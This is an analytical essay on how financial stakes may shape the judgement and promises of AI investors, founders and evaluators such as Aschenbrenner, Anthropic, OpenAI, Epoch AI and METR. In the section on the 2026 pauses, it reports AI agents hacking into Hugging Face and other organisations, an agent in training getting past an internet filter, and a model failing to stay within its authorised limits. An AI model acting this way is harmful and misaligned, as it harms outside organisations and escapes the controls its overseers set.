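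A commenter quoted in Transformer predicts that donors from the AI industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". This is reasonable, but the donors have yet to spend most of their money. Tallinn's published funding priorities are evidence against the prediction in his case, because they include speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch, both of which could cost him a great deal as a shareholder.

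### What would make the promise credible

It is easy to promise to donate future profits, and people can change their minds once they are rich. The Giving Pledge asks billionaires to give away at least half of their wealth. By one count, only 36% of the original signatories who have died kept that promise. Neither the Giving Pledge nor the Giving What We Can pledge, which is popular among effective altruists, is legally binding.

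A binding contract would help, since it could give a charity the right to sue for the money. Donating the shares is a stronger commitment, because the donor normally cannot take them back and gives up most of her personal gain. But she may still influence how the recipient spends the money, and the recipient still has an interest in AI progress because its budget will grow if the company does well.

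An investor who expects AI shares to keep rising always has a reason to wait another year before donating. To prevent this delay, she could commit to a payment schedule, such as selling a fixed number of shares on fixed dates, whatever the price, or donating a set percentage of each year's profits. Giving shares to a foundation doesn't solve the problem by itself, because US private foundations generally have to distribute only about 5% of their assets a year. A foundation that spent 5% of its remaining assets each year, with no investment gains, would have spent about 14% after three years.

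Investors who make this promise also have to say what the money will fund. Money for malaria nets may save many lives, but it doesn't make up for any danger the investment added to AI.

### What investors and founders have committed

The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna have gone furthest. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and in early 2025 the couple moved their stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and remove any appearance of a conflict of interest. Their past giving makes this more believable. They have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

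Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven founders of Anthropic have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer calculated in March that the pledges were together worth about $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. By June the valuation had reached $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The pledges would then be worth roughly $96 billion if the founders still held the same percentage of the company.

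These pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not announced a payment schedule. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little in the early years, but he expects the Anthropic founders to follow through eventually. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which may handle some of the money.) Much of the money could also go to causes other than AI safety, since Dario Amodei discussed giving in a letter that warned about extreme concentration of wealth.

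Even if Amodei keeps his pledge in full, he would still have a large personal stake. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, puts his net worth at $15.5 billion. He would keep about $3.1 billion of that, and if it stayed in Anthropic shares, each 10% rise in the share price would make him about $310 million richer.

| | Commitment | Can they withdraw it? | Payment schedule | Reserved for AI safety? |
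|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit vehicle | Normally not | None announced | No |
| Anthropic's founders | Pledged 80% of their wealth | Yes | None announced | No |
| Tallinn | Says he spends AI proceeds on safety | Yes | None announced, but he makes regular grants | Yes |
| Aschenbrenner and Shulman | No public pledge found | – | – | – |

Aschenbrenner, Shulman and Situational Awareness do not appear to have publicly committed to donating the firm's profits, though they may give privately or plan to give later. Messinger hoped that Aschenbrenner would become a safety funder, but the idea was hers, and his friends defend the fund as a way to gain credibility. Without a public commitment, he can't be accused of breaking a promise or credited with making one.

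A pledge from the two men would also cover only a small part of the fund's profits, because most of them belong to outside investors. In the earlier example of a fund that gains $500 million, the adviser's owners receive about $116 million. If they all donated 80% of this, charity would get $93 million before tax, or 19% of the fund's profit. Tallinn invests his own money, so he could donate all of his profits.

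## Reading founders' earlier decisions

Since nobody can yet check what an investor will do with future profits, readers can look at what he did before he was rich. Past decisions show how someone behaves when money and principle conflict. Some of them are also promises, and keeping those may later mean giving up more money.

### The equity Aschenbrenner turned down

In his June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said that when he left OpenAI, the company offered him equity worth "close to a million dollars" if he signed an exit agreement. He refused, explaining that "freedom is priceless". His own account is the only source for the offer and its value.

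OpenAI's standard exit agreement at the time forbade former employees from ever criticising the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (equity they had already earned), according to a Vox report that Willison (2024) quotes. Vox's follow-up, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, describes two cases in which people had seven days to sign.

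Aschenbrenner's situation was a little different, because he was "right before my cliff". A cliff is the date, usually a year after joining, on which an employee earns the first part of the promised equity. So OpenAI seems to have offered him equity he had not yet earned, which is closer to severance pay than to a threat to take equity he already owned. He made this distinction himself, saying it was "pretty rough" to make people sign for vested equity but that a severance agreement might be different. His agreement isn't public, and its terms may have differed from the standard ones.

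On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any "vested units", whether or not they had signed, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). NBC Los Angeles, relaying CNBC, quotes the same wording. The promise covers only vested equity, so it probably gave Aschenbrenner nothing back.

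Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 and also refused to sign. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald, or about $2 million according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024). In an online discussion, he estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. He was prepared to lose all of it, but the May reversal covered vested equity, so he should have been able to keep it. Aschenbrenner probably lost more, although he had less at stake. But each man's character should be judged by what he expected when he refused.

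### How much a refusal proves

Bayes' rule is a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change one's mind:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

A reader might start out undecided, giving a 50% chance to the claim that Aschenbrenner puts principle before a million dollars. (All the numbers here are invented.) A principled person might still sign, perhaps because he had no wish to criticise OpenAI, so the reader puts the chance that he refuses at 60%. Someone who puts money first might refuse out of anger, or because he expects to earn more by speaking freely, so the reader puts that chance at 15%. The refusal is then four times as likely if the claim is true, and the reader should raise the claim's probability from 50% to 80%.

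That is a big change, but it concerns a million dollars, and Aschenbrenner's stake is now far larger. With $10 billion of capital, twice as much as in the earlier fee example, a 10% gain would earn the adviser $192 million. His share would be roughly $100 million to $140 million, if the fund doesn't have to make up earlier losses first.

We can see what the refusal implies about sums like that by splitting the principled people into those who would also turn down $300 million and those who wouldn't.

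| What the person puts first | Before the refusal | Chance of refusing $1m | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle, even against $300m | 10% | 60% | 16% |
| Principle against $1m, but not against $300m | 40% | 60% | 64% |
| Money | 50% | 15% | 20% |

Aschenbrenner's refusal of a million dollars raises the chance that he would turn down $300 million only from 10% to 16%, because principled people who would take the $300 million refuse a million just as often as those who would turn down both. Even a reader who became certain that he does not put money first could put the chance no higher than 20%.

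Kokotajlo's refusal is stronger evidence because he risked nearly everything he had and did not start a fund soon afterwards. If someone who puts money first had only a 5% chance of doing the same, the reader should be 92% confident that Kokotajlo would turn down a sum of that size, but still only 18% confident that he would turn down $300 million.

Arguably, the share of wealth a person gives up matters more than the dollar amount. In Jones's model, at a risk aversion of 1, losing 85% of one's wealth hurts equally whether one started with $2 million or $400 million. If so, someone who has given up most of a small fortune has shown a good deal about how he would treat a large one. This helps Kokotajlo's case more than Aschenbrenner's, because Aschenbrenner's wealth in 2024 isn't public.

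The refusal may also have been good for business. Aschenbrenner was about to publish an essay on the AI companies' poor security and to raise money from people who admired it, and a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI would have made both harder. If this incentive doubles the chance that a person who puts money first would refuse, from 15% to 30%, the 80% drops to 67% and the 16% to 13%.

The earlier decision is also limited as evidence, whichever numbers are used. OpenAI gave him a document, and he knew that signing it meant selling his silence. A fund manager judging whether AI should slow down never faces such a clear choice, and his holdings can sway him even if he would never take a bribe.

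### The security memo, the firing and FTX

Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal also bears on his character. He told Patel that he wrote the security memo in 2023 and showed it to colleagues and some of OpenAI's leaders. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to members of the board. He says that the leadership was angry, that he got an official warning, and that when OpenAI fired him in April 2024, it told him he was being fired rather than warned again because of that earlier warning.

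He also says that a lawyer questioned him about his loyalty to the company and his views on AGI and government involvement. He says that when he asked what had been confidential in the document he shared with outside researchers, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He considered that line harmless because the company had already announced a four-year plan for its work on controlling such systems. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing the document.

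OpenAI maintains that it fired him for the leak and not for the memo, and the public record doesn't settle who is right. But both sides agree that he raised security concerns internally, including with the board. We can learn most about him from this, because he pressed an unwelcome point on people who could fire him, whatever their reason for later doing so. The leak is harder to interpret. If OpenAI's account is right, he was careless with an employer's information, which would matter to anyone who shares secrets with him now, but if his is right, he followed the normal practice of the time.

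Readers can infer very little about Aschenbrenner's honesty from his earlier job at the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity. The charity's money turned out to come from FTX customers, but Goldman notes that there is no evidence that anyone who worked there knew this or did anything illegal. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had known Bankman-Fried was narcissistic and took extreme risks, and that the two had fallen out over biosecurity grants Aschenbrenner considered poor value. He concluded that he had excused these faults in a successful chief executive, and that people should pay attention to the character of such leaders. His own investors could reasonably consider his character too.

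### Whether the beliefs came before the stake

The legal entity for Aschenbrenner's fund dates from 6 May 2024, according to the Bloomberg company record that kiankyars cites. OpenAI had already fired him by then, so the date is no evidence that he was building a fund while he worked there. The essay came out about a month later. Registering a company in Delaware is quick and cheap, and the fund took no outside money until November, but he was already planning to invest when he published. He didn't hide this. His page *Dwarkesh podcast on SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (2024) dates the interview to 4 June and lists the new investment firm among its topics.

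A stake can't cause a belief that someone already held. His earlier writings therefore matter more than the date of the essay.

The oldest is his 2020 paper "Existential Risk and Growth", which he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell. In it, he argues that faster economic growth can lower the total risk of human extinction even if it raises the risk for a while. Growth shortens the "time of perils", when humanity is at a dangerous level of technology, and makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety.

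Some made-up numbers show how the time effect works. If the dangerous stage lasts 50 years and carries a 0.5% risk of extinction each year, the total risk is 22%. If growth doubles and the stage lasts 25 years, the total falls to 12%. But if the faster growth also doubles the yearly risk, the total is 22% again, and if it quadruples the yearly risk, the total is 40%. So the argument depends on whether the danger comes mainly from having a technology or from developing it too quickly to make it safe. Many people who worry about AI think speed is the main danger, and a general model of economic growth can't show they are wrong.

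In March 2023, before he joined OpenAI, Aschenbrenner published "Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked on it, compared with perhaps 100,000 on making AI more capable, and argued that a serious effort could solve the problem.

| View | Earliest known evidence | His AI stake at the time |
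|---|---|---|
| Faster growth can lower total risk | Paper, 2020 | None known |
| Far too few people work on alignment | Essay, March 2023 | None known |
| AGI could arrive by 2027 or 2028 | Internal document, 2023 (his account) | OpenAI equity he had yet to earn |
| AI companies guard their secrets badly | Security memo, 2023 | OpenAI equity he had yet to earn |
| AGI will become a government project | Talks with outside researchers while at OpenAI (his account) | OpenAI equity he had yet to earn |
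| Trillions will go into chips and power | Essay, June 2024 | Setting up the fund |

This record counts in his favor. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people who fear extinction from AI think he "sold out", but he argued that growth could be good for safety four years before he had a fund that could profit from it. Of his predictions, the one about spending on chips and power most resembles investment advice, and no earlier version of it appears to be public. But it follows fairly directly from his expectation of AGI by 2027 or 2028, which he seems to have held before the fund existed.

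The record doesn't show how running the fund has since affected Aschenbrenner's beliefs. The same doubt arises whenever forecasters start a business based on their forecasts, as former staff of the research group Epoch AI did with the start-up Mechanize. It would be more reassuring if Aschenbrenner had publicly changed his mind about something important in a way that cost the fund money.

### OpenAI's profit cap

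Organisations also make promises, often under more financial pressure than a single person faces. In 2019, OpenAI, until then a non-profit, set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and later investors less. Everything above the caps was to go to the non-profit.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would drop the caps, and did so that October. The non-profit kept control of the company and received a stake of about 26%, which OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

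OpenAI gave two reasons. The first was that it needed far more money than a non-profit could raise. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* adds that Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued the company, had himself given it no chance of success unless it raised billions. The second was that, as Sam Altman told staff, the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many AGI companies.

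OpenAI did need the money. SoftBank had said it could cut a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. But this also shows that the promise was weak, because the investors who would gain from dropping the caps could withhold money until OpenAI dropped them.

How much the non-profit lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had let investors and staff take a total of $1 trillion (an invented figure) before the non-profit got anything. If OpenAI ends up worth $500 billion, the non-profit gets nothing under the caps and $130 billion with a 26% stake. If OpenAI ends up worth $10 trillion, the non-profit gets $9 trillion under the caps and $2.6 trillion with the stake. The new arrangement is better for the non-profit if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if OpenAI builds something that transforms the economy, which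 is the outcome the caps were designed for.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, points out that the non-profit previously held most of the rights to future profits. He concedes that the final deal was much better for the non-profit than OpenAI's earlier plan, but compares this to talking a mugger down to half your money. No court has endorsed his description of the deal as theft. In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit because he had sued too late, which left open whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

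OpenAI broke a smaller promise sooner, according to Aschenbrenner. In 2023 it said it would commit 20% of its computing power over four years to a team studying how to control very capable AI, and it disbanded the team within a year. He told Patel that OpenAI used the commitment to recruit people and then did not keep it, because something else was always more urgent. He is not a neutral witness, but Jan Leike, who led the team, also said as he left that "shiny products" had come before safety.

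### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. A 2024 version already let the company lower its standards if a rival went ahead without similar protection.

A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

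This argument may be correct. A pause by one company out of several might achieve little, and admitting this is more honest than keeping a pledge the company doesn't intend to honour. But Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023. The pledge was valuable because it would apply even when the company had a lot to lose by stopping, and it has the most to lose when rivals are close behind. Under the new wording, the company promises to pause mainly when it would lose the least by doing so.

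The change may have had reasons other than money, and no public evidence shows that investors demanded it. But investors stood to gain from it, and nobody who would lose from it could block it. The same was largely true of OpenAI's caps, except that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object on behalf of the non-profit. OpenAI improved the deal after talks with them.

### The pauses of 2026

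A few months later, both companies stopped work that was worth a lot of money to them. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Axios, the Press Trust of India, Anadolu Agency and Reuters. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding it for success.

| Announced or reported | What stopped | What had happened |
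|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run of this kind, until 28 August | Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside tests of its models' hacking skills; riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
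| OpenAI, by 25 September | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits |

(The Associated Press instead links OpenAI's late-September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.)

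No share price shows what the pauses cost, but The Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised that by a tenth, each month of delay costs the company more than $300 million. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI companies never put safety before money.

Outside pressure explains some of it. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. After that, OpenAI could hardly have ignored the attack. A Senate investigation followed in September, and Axios reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, was already investigating AI companies when OpenAI disclosed its role. A company that cared only about profit would also have wanted to avoid lawsuits, new laws and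 a second attack.

Suppose a company that takes safety seriously has a 90% chance of pausing after a public disaster, and one that cares only about profit has a 70% chance. If a reader is 50% confident that a company takes safety seriously and then sees it pause after a disaster, that confidence should rise to only 56% by Bayes' rule.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. The problem came up in internal tests, and the public learned of the decision from the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic had also just released Claude Opus 5.5, so the delay risked losing customers to a rival. Suppose a company that takes safety seriously would shelve such a model 70% of the time, and one that cares only about profit would do so 35% of the time. A reader who thought it 50% likely that OpenAI takes safety seriously should then move to 67%. The 35% can't be much lower, because a model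 that exceeds its authority is hard to sell to businesses and could get its maker sued. OpenAI was also under some outside pressure, since it was already being investigated.

OpenAI's restraint was also limited. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking abilities, the highest level on its own scale, and two days later it began releasing the model with those abilities restricted. Anthropic's August pause covered only some kinds of training. Both companies have shown that they will stop particular work for a few weeks after something goes wrong. Neither has yet done what Anthropic once pledged, which was to stop before anything went wrong, for as long as necessary and whatever its rivals did.

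## Judging research from people with a stake

Researchers have measured how money affects people's judgement in medicine, bargaining and finance, and their results give some idea of what to expect from AI forecasters with a stake.

### Measured effects of money on judgement

The largest body of evidence is about medical research. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funding source. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

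The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual quality checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. So the bias probably comes from choices that these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, or leaving a bad result unpublished. (Companies may also test better drugs on average, which would explain some of the gap.) An AI forecaster has at least as many choices of this kind, and rarely commits to a method in advance. I expect the effect to run in the same direction in AI, but there is no reason to expect it to be the same size.

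Experiments can show whether the stake itself causes the bias. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) describe experiments in which pairs of students read testimony about a road accident. One student played an injured motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. They negotiated a settlement for small amounts of real money. Before negotiating, each student guessed what a judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for accuracy. When students knew their roles before reading, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

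The students were assigned their roles at random, so their earlier opinions can't explain the difference. This is self-serving bias, the tendency to sincerely believe that what benefits you is true or fair, and it seems to arise while people are reading the evidence. That makes the views Aschenbrenner formed before he had a fund more reliable than his reading of anything published since. However, the students were amateurs playing for a few dollars. Most AI investors also believed in AI before they bought shares, so some of their disagreement with everyone else doesn't come from their financial stake.

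The closest parallel to AI forecasts is share analysts' recommendations, because anyone can check them later. A bank that underwrites a company's stock market listing sells the new shares to investors, and its analysts often recommend the same shares afterwards. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied companies that listed in 1990 and 1991. Over the following year, shares recommended by the company's own bank did roughly 18 percentage points worse than shares recommended by other banks. Investors partly allowed for this bias, but not enough to offset it. Prices rose by 2.7% when the company's own bank recommended the shares and by 4.4% when another bank did.

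Unlike these analysts, a hedge fund manager loses his own money if he is wrong, so his trades may be better evidence of his beliefs than his interviews are.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The industry-funded share grew from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another.

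In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) found that half of the social media papers in top journals had industry ties that authors could be expected to disclose, such as past funding or jobs. Most of these ties were not disclosed. Papers with ties also tended to focus less on the effects of how whole platforms work.

These two studies suggest that company money affects which questions researchers ask and whose answers get attention. They don't show that the answers are wrong, since companies may simply fund good researchers. Nobody seems to have compared the accuracy of AI forecasts from people with and without a financial stake, so the individual cases matter more.

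### "Situational Awareness" as analysis and as a pitch

Two months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, Kannegieter (2024) pointed out in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner was raising money for a fund based on the same thesis, and that financial incentives to hype AI call for close scrutiny. But a forecaster with a financial stake can still be right, and some of the essay's predictions for specific dates can now be checked.

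The table draws on several sources. The research group Epoch AI published a ranking of data centres by power in September 2026, and OpenAI measured its own model on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the speed of research inside Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Prediction in June 2024 | Record by November 2026 | Result |
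|---|---|---|
| Worldwide AI investment reaches about $500bn in 2026 | Four US companies planned about $725bn of capital spending, though not all of it for AI | Right, perhaps too low |
| The largest training cluster needs about 1 gigawatt in 2026 | The largest AI data centre in operation had about 0.95 gigawatts | Right |
| Models master GPQA within "a generation or two" | OpenAI's o1 beat human experts in September 2024 | Right |
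| A big technology company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100bn a year by mid-2026 | OpenAI's total revenue ran at just over $40bn in August | Apparently missed |
| AI research by AI squeezes a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, once AGI exists | Anthropic made about two years of progress in one, with people still in charge | Not due, but early signs point this way |
| AGI is "strikingly plausible" by 2027 | No agreement that it exists | Not due |
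| Some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | A voluntary accord with AI companies in September 2026 | Not due, and little sign of it |

Aschenbrenner called the revenue figure a naive extrapolation, so the miss shouldn't count heavily against him. The miss still shows that he was too optimistic about how soon companies would earn back their AI spending, though he was right about how much they would spend. Doubt about that timing brought down the fund's shares in July. His correct predictions about spending and power both follow from his assumption that companies would keep building larger clusters, so they count for less than two independent successes.

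Some of Kannegieter's own sceptical claims have held up less well. He argued that language models cannot reason, citing a puzzle test called ARC on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original series. Kannegieter has no known stake in AI, but on this point he was less accurate than the man who was promoting a fund.

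His complaints about presentation hold up better. Aschenbrenner gave his caveats less prominence than his headline claims, which were much more definite, and used the word "hallucination", the term for a model confidently making things up, only once in 165 pages. He acknowledged that AI companies might run out of good training data, but mostly answered that insiders were optimistic. We would expect someone with a self-serving bias to leave out or play down obstacles, but we would expect the same of anyone writing to persuade. Kannegieter estimated about a 50% chance that high-quality public text would run out by 2028, so that dispute is still open.

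In more than two years, Situational Awareness appears to have published no policy papers, forecasts or data under its own name. Its known analysis consists of letters to investors, which reached the public through the press, and its founder's private conversations with officials. Publishing its research would give away its trades, so a hedge fund has a good reason not to. But as far as an outsider can see, Messinger's "cross between a hedge fund and a think tank" is a hedge fund whose founder wrote a well-known essay. Readers can check that essay, but not what Aschenbrenner now tells officials in private, when he has much more money at stake.

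### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a non-profit that collects data on AI progress and sells no investments. Many forecasters depend on its figures, including critics of the AI companies. In November 2024 it launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which the best models scored under 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them with their solutions.

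Critics objected that some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying, and might have refused if they had. OpenAI could also have trained its model on the test, which would have made the score worthless. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, but admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some solutions back to check whether it had.

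A verbal agreement is a weak safeguard, and readers had no way to allow for a funder they didn't know about. But in April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, which was inconvenient for OpenAI. Publishing that score counts against the idea that OpenAI's money had bought Epoch's silence. The score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because Epoch's test and OpenAI's used different versions of the model, different amounts of computing power and partly different problems.

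Any remaining concern about Epoch AI's funding should now focus on a different company, Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts from Coefficient Giving totaling about $34.6 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's main backers are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation's assets include Anthropic shares. The list gives the date and amount of each gift, and the purpose of some, so this time readers can take the connection into account.

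The start-up Mechanize raises a different problem. Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded it in April 2025 to build simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do ordinary jobs. They said their eventual goal was to automate all work. Their investors included Patrick Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who had also backed Aschenbrenner. About four weeks before the founding, Erdil and Barnett had argued in an Epoch newsletter that most of AI's economic value would come from automating work in general rather than from automating research, which is also an argument for starting a company like Mechanize.

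Some people in AI safety felt that Epoch, which safety donors had supported, had trained people to speed up the technology it was supposed to track. The founders answer that automation will make people far richer and that somebody will build it anyway. They have a fair defence against the narrower charge of bias. Erdil had published much longer timelines than Aschenbrenner's, and someone who wanted to excite investors would have had reason to publish shorter ones. They may also have founded the company because they already believed the argument. It is sensible to judge the newsletter article by its reasoning, and to treat what the three publish about automation from now on as the work of company founders.

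### Eric Schmidt's commission and think tank

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, could influence policy more directly. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, until it closed in 2021. In its final report, the commission called AI central to competition with China and recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

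CNBC's *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington* (2022) reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. He had to declare his interests to the government, but the public couldn't see the declarations. A spokeswoman said he had followed the rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any. Walter Shaub, a former head of the US Office of Government Ethics, considered the investments a conflict of interest even though they were legal.

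It is hard to say what difference the conflict made. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also sat on the commission, and more federal money for AI could also help their companies. But Congress chose the question because it was already worried about China, so a commission without Schmidt might well have recommended much the same. The public could also check some of the work. A privacy group sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to open its meetings.

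Schmidt's later think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, has no such obligation. He founded and funded it in 2021, and it hired many of the commission's staff and has continued to promote similar ideas. Schmidt has the investments and can also choose the questions it studies, so its recommendations are weaker evidence than the commission's, even where the wording is the same.

Schmidt's defenders can point to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. It argues against an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI, partly because China might sabotage one. This shows that he doesn't support every plan for going faster. But a government project could also take business away from private AI companies, so an investor in those companies loses little by opposing one. The paper's position therefore isn't a clear statement against interest, meaning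 a claim that would cost the speaker money if people believed it.

### METR and the holders of Anthropic shares

Safety organisations can have conflicts too, and in September 2026 METR became the main example. METR tests the most capable AI models and assesses whether their makers can control them. Dario Amodei had just named it as a suitable outside evaluator for Anthropic. Bass (2026), a Substack author, replied in a post that METR depended on Anthropic's success. Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that the post drew nearly five million views, but did not verify Bass's claims.

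Bass argued that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation holds a fortune in Anthropic shares and funds the network of organisations around METR, so METR can't risk harming Anthropic. He added that the same money supports the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose grantees write about AI risk, and that fear of AI creates work for evaluators.

The couple donated a large stake in Anthropic. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that it was at most 0.8% of the company, or $7.7 billion at May's valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz says the shares are "entirely in our foundation" with "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says the shares did not go to his organisation. The latest tax return of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, shows $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't name Anthropic, so Bass's claim that the shares make up most of its portfolio is unconfirmed.

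The weak part of the charge is the link between this money and METR. METR's list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule them out. Protos' *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* reports that both support METR, but gives no amounts. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022, and that METR later sought other donors. METR announced $71 million of new commitments in the six months before Bass's post.

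METR's own list contains better evidence of a connection to Anthropic shares. It names the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn backs, and individuals from Jane Street, which bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt FTX in 2024. The list includes many donors with no obvious link to the company as well, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. (Schmidt Sciences, one of Eric Schmidt's charities, is there too.)

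METR says that it has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. The rule used to be looser. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. The current wording still doesn't cover outside shareholders like Tallinn, or former employees who kept their shares.

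Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. An evaluator that holds no equity can still have a donor who does.

METR also depends on the AI companies for large amounts of free computing on their models and for access to unreleased ones. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes a disclosure in which METR said this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that some staff on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. I think relying on the companies for computing and access is a more serious problem than the donated shares, because Anthropic can end METR's access itself but has no say over what Tallinn or Moskovitz give.

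On 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An evaluator under Anthropic's influence would be unlikely to publish this when the company was weeks away from its stock market listing.

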